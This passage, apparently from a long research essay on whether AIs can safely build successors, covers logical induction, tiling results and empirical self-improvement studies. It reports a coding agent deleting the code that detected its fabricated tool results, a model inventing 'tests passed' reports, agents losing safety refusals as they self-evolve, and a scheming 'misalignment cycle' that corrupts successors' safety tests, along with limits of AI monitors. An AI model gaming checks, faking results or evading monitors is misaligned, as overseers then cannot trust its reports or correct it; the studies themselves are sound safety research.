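Bowkis and colleagues argue that delegation can fail even if no agent is scheming. Alignment research includes many judgements that people are bad at checking, such as how well the results of an experiment on one model apply to a more capable one. If people train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", from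 which the model being tested could infer the test's purpose.

The studies may also share the same flaws, because the agents that produce them have the same training. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. They run ten studies, each with a 50% chance of exposing a scheming agent and no chance of wrongly flagging an honest one. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and could not have exposed a scheming agent. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would hardly change it.

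Bowkis and colleagues want a well-calibrated estimate that shows low risk, and they think agents will first have to become reliable at these hard-to-check judgements. In physics, later experiments often correct a mistaken judgement, but here people might discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous AI.

Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) separates two kinds of handoff that these proposals often combine. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them great harm if it chooses to. They hand over decisions when they let it choose what happens, even if someone still formally approves each step. An honest and obedient AI could deserve trust but not control over decisions, because its long-term aims might differ from theirs. Kokotajlo expects companies to hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

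A comment on that post, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, lists three requirements for handing over all decisions. On work that is extremely hard to check, the AIs must be wise and competent, and they must really be trying to do what people want. They must also not seek power for themselves. These requirements are close to Fallenstein's two conditions. The commenter thinks the first two may be harder to meet than the third. He also thinks it could be right to give up control of AIs that have a serious chance of scheming, if the alternatives are worse. That would abandon Fallenstein's demand for justified confidence in the first AI.

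### Handing over little by little

All these standards depend on someone deciding when to hand over the work. In 2014 Yudkowsky expected a more gradual process, in which AI would help with low-level improvements on the way to human-level AI, much as compilers spare programmers from writing machine code. Christiano said he would not be surprised if AI took over most of the tasks AI researchers were then doing, long before it was broadly human-level.

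That is roughly what has happened. According to Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, AI agents were writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its systems by November 2026. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. But the companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028, although some of their leaders admit that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough.

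Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", which is the induction in reverse. A misaligned agent corrupts its successor's training data or safety tests, and the successor, which is misaligned and more capable, does the same to the next one. Fallenstein's plan relies on close observation at every step to prevent this. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in every million of all transcripts. Almost none of the agents' work is therefore checked except by other AIs. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to governments how much reviewing and decision-making they have handed over to AIs.

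*Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's paper about its own AI system, describes how the limits on an AI system can change without anyone deciding to change them. Many of the researchers let agents run without asking for permission, because long jobs would otherwise stall waiting for approval. The paper rejects giving AI authority over human safety and calls for clear rules on who grants what authority. It also admits that, while the researchers were building the system, the limits depended on what was convenient.

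## Whether the obstacle remains when beliefs are probabilities

An AI that supervises its successors has to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot do this, because of Löb's theorem. Christiano's agent weighs probabilities, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but other paradoxes of self-reference might.

Christiano had worked on such paradoxes before his 2014 post. In 2013, he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano brought the central idea to a week-long MIRI workshop.

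### A language that describes its own probabilities

In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for each language in a richer one, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. An objection to the second approach, given in the draft quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), is that it leaves many sentences of interest undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

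Christiano and his co-authors instead give every sentence a probability, including sentences about those probabilities. Write P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ. P has to be coherent, which means among other things that contradictions get 0 and that P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). P should also describe itself correctly. The obvious way to require this is to demand, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, that

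a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if P gives rain a probability of 30%, it should be certain that this probability is between 29% and 31%. It should also be certain of such a statement only when the statement is true.

No P can meet this demand. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why with a sentence G that means "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the demand requires P to assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". G means the same thing, so P(G) is 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and by the second half of the demand P(G) is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

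The draft's reflection principle keeps only the first half: if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. This is enough to give a consistent probability to the sentence X from Christiano's later post, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If P(X) were below 50%, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to X. If P(X) were above 50%, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so 0 to X. Both cases are contradictory, so P(X) must be exactly 50%. P assigns probability 1 to P(X) lying between any two limits on either side of 50%, however close, but probability 50% to P(X) being just below 50%. A reasoner can therefore have a stable belief about X if it tolerates a tiny uncertainty about its own probabilities.

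The same principle forces P(G) to be 1. G is therefore false, even though P assigns it probability 1. P's error about its own value is smaller than any positive fraction, but it means that P cannot also assign probability 1 to the claim that the reflection principle always holds. If it did, it would have to assign probability 1 to everything that follows from G and the principle together, including a contradiction. G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", so the principle would give that statement, and therefore G, probability 1, which contradicts P(G) < 1. P can satisfy the principle but cannot be certain that it does, much as a sound proof system cannot prove its own soundness. This matters less for Christiano's agent, which acts on expected values and does not need to be certain of anything.

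Nobody could build an agent from this result. The proof matches each candidate P with the set of coherent probability assignments that describe P correctly, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some P belongs to its own set. The theorem gives no way to find that P. P must also assign probability 1 to everything its proof system proves and 0 to everything the system refutes, which no computer program can do for a system as strong as Peano arithmetic. P therefore has no uncertainty about the trillionth digit of pi, which makes it a poor model of an AI that is uncertain about that digit.

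### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction replaces this ideal P with probabilities that a program can compute and improve from day to day. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover outputs new theorems each day.

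The traders in this market are programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Each must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

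Suppose a share in a sentence and a share in its negation each cost 30 cents. A trader can buy both for 60 cents and be sure of collecting $1, whatever the sentence means. If the market kept offering such bargains, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must stop offering them. Similarly, if the market priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell the shares for an average profit of about 5 cents each.

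Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces such prices. It simulates the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single trading firm. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days the firm can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. Suitable prices always exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader could buy X whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, X would have no stable price.

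These prices come to reflect a trust in proof systems that an agent limited to proofs cannot have in its own system. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that its proof system contains no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols. An inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic can also learn to trust much stronger systems in this way, so it does not have to move to ever weaker ones. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length. Trust in consistency is also weaker than trust in soundness, because a consistent system such as U₀ need not be sound.

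### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that a friend can read your beliefs with a brain scanner, and they consider the claim "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to think it is false, and if you become confident that it is false, you have reason to think it is true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability should settle so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it above or below. A logical inductor behaves the same way on a sequence of such sentences about its own probabilities. Its probabilities converge to 80%, and no efficient trader can find a pattern that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

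An inductor also learns to avoid predictable changes in its probabilities. For example, it does not give a design a 40% chance of being good while expecting to raise that to 60% next week, because it makes any change it foresees immediately.

The self-trust theorem covers what an inductor should believe if it finds out that it will be confident later. For each day n, take a sentence φ, a threshold p and a later day m. Let t be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let w be a weight that depends on the probability the inductor will give φ on day m: w is 0 if that probability is p or less, 1 if it exceeds p by at least a small margin δ, and in between it rises in a straight line. Writing Eₙ for the inductor's expected values on day n, the theorem is

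Eₙ(t × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w),

where ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(w) gives the rough version: P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p. If an inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, it should now be at least about 95% sure of φ on that supposition, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely.

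Suppose the drug company's AI has an inductor's beliefs, and that releasing a safe drug is worth 1 and releasing a harmful one −50, both invented values. If the AI leaves the decision to its later self, and that self releases only drugs it is more than 99% sure are safe, a release is worth at least about 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 on average. The AI can approve this arrangement today without knowing which drugs it will release or why. An agent limited to proofs could not take the corresponding step.

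### Why the threshold has to be soft

The theorem needs the gradual weight w, because it would be false with a sharp threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the sentence φ, "on day m, I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learns that its later probability for φ will be 50% or more, it knows that φ is false, so it should give φ a probability of about 0. A sharp rule of self-trust would instead require a probability of at least 50%.

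With the soft threshold at p = 50%, the two sides of the theorem agree. φ is true only if the later probability is below 50%, and then w is 0, so t × w is always 0. The right side is also close to 0, because the later probability will be so close to 50% that any excess over 50% is tiny compared with the margin δ.

If the threshold is lowered to 49% and δ is set at 1 percentage point, w is close to 1 whichever side of 50% the later probability falls on, because that probability will be almost exactly 50%. The inductor gives φ about a 50% chance of being true, which is more than the 49% the theorem requires. It trusts its later self as long as the question does not depend on differences too fine for it to predict.

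This also shows how an inductor avoids the trap in the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof uses a sentence L, "if L is provable, then P". In the inductor's version, "I will give L more than 99%" replaces "L is provable", and P is "this poison is safe", which the inductor knows to be false. L then amounts to "I will not give L more than 99%", which is nearly the same kind of sentence as φ. The inductor gives L about 99% and still believes the poison is unsafe.

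The result resembles Christiano's idea of trusting oneself as one trusts a wise peer. An inductor normally defers to its later opinions but can overrule them when it knows they concern a paradox.

### What the theorem does not cover

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give absurd probabilities for the first million days and still meet the criterion. They also write that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime", and that in general nobody can compute how long its probabilities take to become accurate.

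The error matters most for unlikely events. Suppose an inductor thinks there is a 2% chance that it will later be more than 95% sure that a radical new design is good, and the error in the theorem is still 0.01. The theorem then guarantees only a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.009 that the design is good and the inductor will be that sure of it. Given that the inductor will be that sure, the guaranteed minimum chance that the design is good is 0.009/0.02, or 45%. An AI that needed a 96% chance before handing over could not rely on the theorem.

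The theorem also concerns the same algorithm on a later day, after it has seen more theorems and done more calculation. Christiano counts this later self as a successor, but MIRI was mainly interested in an AI that rewrites its code or builds a different AI. An inductor can learn how reliable another program is in the same way it learns other things. If it gets feedback on its estimates on a regular schedule, its errors will average out to zero over time. But it would have no such feedback for a successor unlike any earlier one.

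An AI that considers building B must also estimate what would happen if it did, even when it is nearly certain that it won't. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly explain what would follow if the theorem were false. After the theorem was proved in 1994, anything followed from its being false, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor is not guaranteed to give reasonable answers to such questions. It also does not choose actions, and nobody can direct it to think about B in particular.

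Its self-trust is also limited to beliefs. If a later version has accurate beliefs but different goals, the AI can rely on that version's estimate of whether a drug is safe, but it may be wrong to let that version decide whether to release the drug.

### Estimates that a new argument can overturn

A logical inductor learns from long sequences of similar questions. Christiano later took up an approach that starts instead from an argument about the particular case. He, Neyman and Xu, all at the Alignment Research Center, set it out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

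They start from the way mathematicians estimate how many pairs x and x + 2 below N are both prime. Nobody has proved how often this happens, but a random number below N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating the two events as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and so about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. Accounting for known connections between the two, such as x + 2 being odd whenever x is an odd prime, raises the estimate by about 30%.

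Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that makes such estimates for any mathematical quantity. This "heuristic estimator" would take a question and a set of arguments, and give a best guess that later arguments could change. It should obey the usual rules for expected values, accept anything a proof establishes, ignore irrelevant arguments, and treat two quantities as independent until given an argument that they are related. Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator with all the properties they list.

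An estimator of this kind could be very useful for judging a successor from its code. Suppose the drug company's new design has two safety checks, each missing 1% of harmful drugs. If the checks are independent, a harmful drug will get past both 1 time in 10,000. An argument that both rely on the same faulty database could raise that estimate to 1 in 100, without anyone running the design or proving a theorem about all its behaviour. Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove, and an estimator does not need proofs, so it might avoid the obstacle as a logical inductor does. Nobody can establish that it would until someone finds an estimator with the right properties.

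Its probabilities might also be unsuitable for Christiano's own rule about handing over. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. But an estimator that treats "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the estimator's probabilities leave out the chance that someone will find an argument like the one about even numbers, and they do not require the probabilities to be calibrated. They even expect that a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. An AI deciding about a successor would have to allow separately for arguments it had missed.

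### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent impossibility result seems at first to threaten Christiano's whole argument. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in the title. They define them strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. On every question it either answers correctly or abstains, and if it answers at random, every answer it might give must be correct.
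- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

The proof first covers the task of deciding whether a program always stops, then extends to other tasks, including deciding whether a program is harmless. The harmlessness case is easier to follow. Let A be a system that examines programs, always finishes, and does no harm while it runs. Let D be a program that runs A on D's own code. If A reports that D is harmless, D does something harmful, and otherwise D does nothing more. A report that D is harmless would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives one, and D never does any harm. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that D is harmless, but A cannot report it.

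The people who trust A can solve the problem because they assume that A is accurate. A cannot use that assumption, just as the agent that acts on proofs cannot use the soundness of its proof system. Adding the missing answer to A helps only temporarily. The improved system can report that D is harmless, but someone can then write a new program that runs the improved system and recreates the problem. Similarly, each system in the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ needs a stronger one to show that it can be trusted.

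Christiano's agent accepts that some of its beliefs are false, so it is not accurate in this sense and the main theorem does not apply to it. But Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that make limited errors. If such a system answers "halts" with probability q above zero, the program must halt with probability within 0.25 of q.

They then describe a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate q. If q appears to be above 0.5, the program runs forever, and if it appears to be below 0.5, the program halts. Each possible value of q leads to a different result:

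| How often the system answers "halts" | How often the program halts | Within 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | No |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | No |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | No |
| Never | At least 99% | The rule does not apply |

A system that obeys the rule can therefore never answer "halts" about a program that halts at least 99% of the time. So the result applies to some agents that accept errors, but only if their errors are limited on every question they answer. Calibration in the usual sense is a weaker condition, because it concerns averages over many claims. A logical inductor gives about 50% to each sentence like X. Each sentence is either true or false, so the inductor is off by about half every time but right on average. The result does not rule out the calibrated beliefs Christiano asks for.

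It does conflict with a strict reading of his definition of a human-level reasoner, which requires the agent's estimate of any mathematical quantity to be as good as ours. People who know that an agent is reliable can be surer of some facts about programs like D than the agent can. This does little harm when the agent is choosing a successor, because D is harmless only as long as A does not approve it, and A is therefore right to reject it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call on the system examining them may not be implausible once AI systems have general abilities. Versions of an AI that watch and predict one another, as in Fallenstein's plan, would be one place to look for such programs.

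### Tiling results for agents that make choices

Tiling requires an agent to approve of how its successor chooses, as well as to trust its successor's beliefs. In November 2024, Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* reported one "limited tiling result" for agents that reason by logical induction. Demski credited the result to a colleague and hoped to improve it significantly. The proof assumes a way of evaluating actions the agent does not take, and finding one is among the problems that Garrabrant and colleagues left open.

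In March 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory. Such an agent carries out the plan it would have judged best before it observed anything, which removes one common reason for an agent to rewrite itself. Suppose an AI can get help today only if others expect it to return the favour tomorrow. If it will reconsider tomorrow, when it already has the help, it may see no reason to return the favour. So it would like to change its code today to make sure that it does. An updateless agent returns the favour anyway, because doing so was part of the best plan, and has no need to change its code.

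The main theorem depends on strong assumptions. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later attempt to weaken them, summarises it, the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if its initial probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient. The theorem also assumes what the title calls "faith in joint argmax", roughly the agent's confidence that its separate choices will add up to the best overall plan.

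A logically omniscient agent already knows everything that follows from its successor's code, so assuming omniscience removes the need for Vingean reflection. And an agent with no strict preference for modifying itself might still accept a change it considers equally good, which could be bad if the agent has overlooked something.

The later work claims to replace omniscience with a single condition on a logical inductor. It also allows the agent's choices to fall short of the best plan, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero over time. It still assumes that the probabilities of different branches are independent, unless one accepts a weaker standard than full optimality.

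An average loss that shrinks toward zero is a weak safeguard when one mistake can do great harm. Suppose an agent loses 2,000, the penalty for a bad successor in the earlier example, on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. By day 1,000,000 it has made seven such mistakes, but its average loss is only 0.014 a day. If the first mistake puts a harmful successor in control, the agent gets no later decisions that could bring the average down.

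### How far the mathematics supports each side

The mathematical results on beliefs support Christiano's view. Garrabrant and colleagues required only that no efficient trader could exploit their algorithm's prices. Self-trust followed from this, along with calibration and sensible probabilities for digits of pi. One would expect this if trusting one's later judgement is a special case of reasoning well under logical uncertainty. If so, the Löbian obstacle results largely from demanding proof, and an agent that accepts a small chance of error does not need proof.

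MIRI can reply that its researchers had to develop this theory deliberately, two years after Christiano's post, and that it covers the easier part of the problem. The tiling results for agents that make choices either assume omniscience or leave other gaps, such as how to evaluate actions not taken. None of them shows that a limited agent will correctly judge the first successor much more capable than itself. Christiano never claimed to have such a theorem. He expected good general estimation to be enough, which the mathematics neither proves nor rules out.

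Neither side can apply these theorems directly to today's AI systems, because nobody has shown that a trained language model meets the logical induction criterion even approximately.

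## How errors add up over many changes, and what caution costs

The theorems don't establish how often an AI would misjudge a successor. Even rare mistakes could matter, because each later version starts from the one before it. Yudkowsky called every self-modification potentially critical for this reason, but Christiano expected few modifications to matter.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose each change to the drug company's AI has an independent 1% chance of altering its goal. The probability that the goal survives n changes is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 changes and 0.004% for 1,000. For a 99% chance of keeping its goal, the AI would have to reduce the risk per change to about 0.05% if it makes 20 changes, or 0.001% if it makes 1,000.

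Nobody can establish a risk this low by counting failures. Being 95% confident that the risk is below 0.05% requires about 6,000 independent trials without a failure, and an AI that makes 20 changes provides only 20.

If a predecessor observes its successor and reverses nine failures in ten, the risk per change falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the goal survives 1,000 changes rises to 37%. But if neither version can recognise a fifth of all failures, and the predecessor reverses nine in ten of the rest, the risk per change is 0.28% and the goal's chance of surviving 1,000 changes is only 6%. A second observer with the same blind spot raises that chance to only 12%, whereas two independent observers without a blind spot would raise it to 90%.

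Failures may also be correlated from one change to the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's whole method of judging designs is flawed, in which case each change has a 10% risk of altering the goal. Otherwise, no change alters it. The first change still has a 1% risk overall, but the goal now has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 changes.

| Assumption | Goal survives 20 changes | Goal survives 1,000 changes |
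|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risk per change | 82% | 0.004% |
| Predecessor catches nine failures in ten | 98% | 37% |
| Same, but both versions miss a fifth of all failures | 95% | 6% |
| Both versions miss every failure | 82% | 0.004% |
| No predecessor watching, 10% chance that the whole method is flawed | 91% | 90% |

A long series of changes is therefore safer when the changes are correlated with each other, though correlation between the AI and its observers makes the series more dangerous. Correlated changes also make a good record more informative. If people can confirm that 20 changes in a row left the goal intact, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10% to about 1.3%.

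### Tens of changes or thousands

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues that the relevant number of changes is much closer to 20 than to 1,000. He thinks bugs are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI. After that, a few improvements make the AI so much better at design that its earlier work becomes obsolete. Ten gains of 30% multiply its efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. The first AI's method therefore only has to work until a far more capable version can replace it.

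Real projects produce many small gains, so Christiano suggests collecting changes until they add up to a 30% improvement, then deploying them all at once. He estimates this reduces speed by less than 25%, and probably by much less. The loss is almost zero early in each cycle and never more than 23%, because just before deployment the old version still works at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it would have with all the changes installed. If progress is proportional to the efficiency of the version doing the work, the average loss is about 13%.

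Batching reduces the number of handovers but not necessarily the number of mistakes. If a package contains 100 small changes, each with an independent 1% risk of altering the goal, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Christiano answers that ordinary software updates also combine many small features, and although they often fail, failure is not overwhelmingly likely. He adds that related changes tend to fail together, so the risk of a package can be much lower than if they failed independently.

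Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thought a 30% gain was quite large even for a major software change in machine learning, though he was not sure how much this affected Christiano's argument. An AI becomes 13.8 times as efficient after ten gains of 30%, 54 gains of 5% or 264 gains of 1%. If each change carries an independent 1% risk of losing the goal, the goal has a 90% chance of surviving ten changes, a 58% chance of surviving 54 and a 7% chance of surviving 264.

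But a change that brings a 1% gain may be much less dangerous than one that brings 30%. If it carries about a twenty-sixth of the risk, reaching a 30% gain through small changes is no riskier overall than making one large change. Christiano also expects small improvements to be easier to oversee, because the old version can consider the new one's arguments and judge its finished work. So Dewey's doubt is a serious problem for Christiano only if a change's risk does not shrink along with its benefit.

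### Bugs that conceal themselves

Mistakes that spoil an AI's predictions are unlikely to last long enough to accumulate. Christiano worries most about design errors that stay hidden, presumably because they produce an AI with a reason to hide them. He expects these to be rare, because such an error has to change what the AI is optimising while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended.

Christiano also expects observers to catch most of them. Bugs usually appear in situations nobody anticipated, and he thinks a single situation is unlikely to make several supervisory systems fail at once. This assumes that the observers share few blind spots. An AI that wants to deceive them also has to work out when deception will benefit it, and he points out that others can monitor that calculation.

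Another reason comes from computer security, where bugs are most dangerous because attackers search for improbable ways to exploit them. A program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data rarely changes its own code in a subtle way unless an attacker has arranged it. Christiano argues that AI design generally has no such attacker. The closest equivalent is the AI's own drive to maximise its goals, which he does not consider similar enough to matter.

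Christiano also considers the objection that a small error could turn a good design into a harmful one. He replies that people can choose a design for which every design between it and a deceptive AI either does not work or is obviously harmful. To do this, they would have to know how small errors change their system's behaviour, which is difficult when the system's workings come from training.

### A program that rewrites itself and tests the result

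Researchers have since built programs that modify themselves repeatedly. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. They considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tests each change instead.

The search starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model stays the same, and the agent can change only the code around it, such as its editing tools. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed search procedure picks an existing agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The procedure tests the resulting agent on software problems and keeps it if it can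 still edit code.

The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software tasks, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers had the original agent write all the changes, progress soon tapered off. The later agents had therefore become better at improving agents as well as at solving the test problems.

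In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. The invented results included a report that tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the program record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

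One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible.

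The result weakens Christiano's argument from computer security. Nobody was attacking the system, but a search that rewards high scores finds faults in the scoring much as an attacker would. A predecessor that judged successors by this score would have preferred the cheat to the honest partial solution. But the deletion was obvious to anyone who read the code, and nothing suggests that the agent had a hidden aim. The agent defeated an automatic check, which is much easier than deceiving a careful reader.

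Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the search procedure that selected them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another follow-up, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. This measure is closer to what Christiano's agent has to estimate, because a successor's value depends partly on the successors it will build.

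### What happens to safety while agents improve at something else

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but their main tests measured only coding. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents stay safe as they learn from experience. They had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies for later use, without changing the language model. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, and only 54.4% afterwards with its notes available. If each round reduced the refusal rate by the same proportion, that proportion was about 18%.

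In another of their experiments, two language models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had invented. The researchers tested the models' safety every ten steps and found that it gradually declined.

In the earlier arithmetic, each change either alters the goal or leaves it intact, so it does not cover gradual decline. If each version is 1% less careful than the one before, a predecessor that compares its successor only with itself may never see a difference worth acting on. After 100 steps, 63% of the original care is gone. Someone has to compare each version with the first to notice the decline.

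Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from their successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained misleading experience, such as records of refunds that had received good ratings. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models repeated what had worked before even though it harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a model offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often agents would form such memories. But an AI that remembered only which drugs had passed their trials could make the same kind of mistake.

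*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had rewritten their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that had not. The agents worked as assistants to a fictional person, with access to 89 files on topics such as health and finances. They received feedback on whether they had completed their tasks, but not on whether they had acted safely. The self-modified agents completed 47% of later tasks, compared with 36% for the unmodified agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unmodified agents failed none.

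The unmodified agents had zero failures because the researchers had searched for tests that those agents would pass and the modified ones would fail. Across all 3,435 tests tried during the search, the modified agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unmodified ones failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the modified agent failed, and in 242 only the unmodified one did. Self-modification made the agents less safe on balance, though it sometimes made them safer. Neither rate represents ordinary use, because the tests came from a search for failures.

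Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, which resembles Christiano's proposal to monitor the calculation behind a deception. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures in agents that had rewritten their instructions or memory, but only 55% in those that had rewritten their tools. For example, one self-written tool removed sensitive details only on request. An agent can use such a tool without any suspicious reasoning, because the fault is in the tool. These agents were not trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment does not show how well the monitor would work against a deceptive agent.

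*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a much broader claim, arguing that safety inevitably erodes in a society of agents that keeps evolving in isolation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey published in October 2026, treats this as a design constraint rather than a universal law because the argument depends on formal assumptions. The survey adds that harmful results under attack do not establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. To find out, researchers would need to offer agents a stream of harmless possible changes, apply the same safety tests throughout, and record what evidence the agents used, rejected or lacked.

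### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI may also use its own writing to train a successor. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can transmit traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession and made cat jokes in its answers.

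If the drug company's AI had a slight preference for drugs that merely pass their trials, it might transmit that preference to its successor through training data about an unrelated subject. Someone who checked the data for bad advice could find nothing wrong. Good traits could be transmitted the same way, but the effect makes inspecting training data a less reliable way to find out what a successor has inherited.

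The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model's numbers unchanged. If this is correct, developers might avoid the effect by training successors differently. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

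### What agents without stable goals can show

None of these agents resembles the ones in the dispute between Christiano and MIRI. Nobody has shown that these agents pursue a lasting goal. The agents in *SEABench* adopted changes that helped with the current task and received no feedback on safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept any new agent that could still edit code. Neither the *SEABench* agents nor those in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to decide, as Christiano's agent does, whether a successor was safe enough to build.

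The experiments show that improving at a task does not preserve other good behaviour by default. Christiano's argument does not require it to, because his agent shares its makers' preferences. But his confidence in "normal empirical methods" depends on tests that cover what people value, and in these experiments agents often got worse at things the researchers did not score while improving on the things they did.

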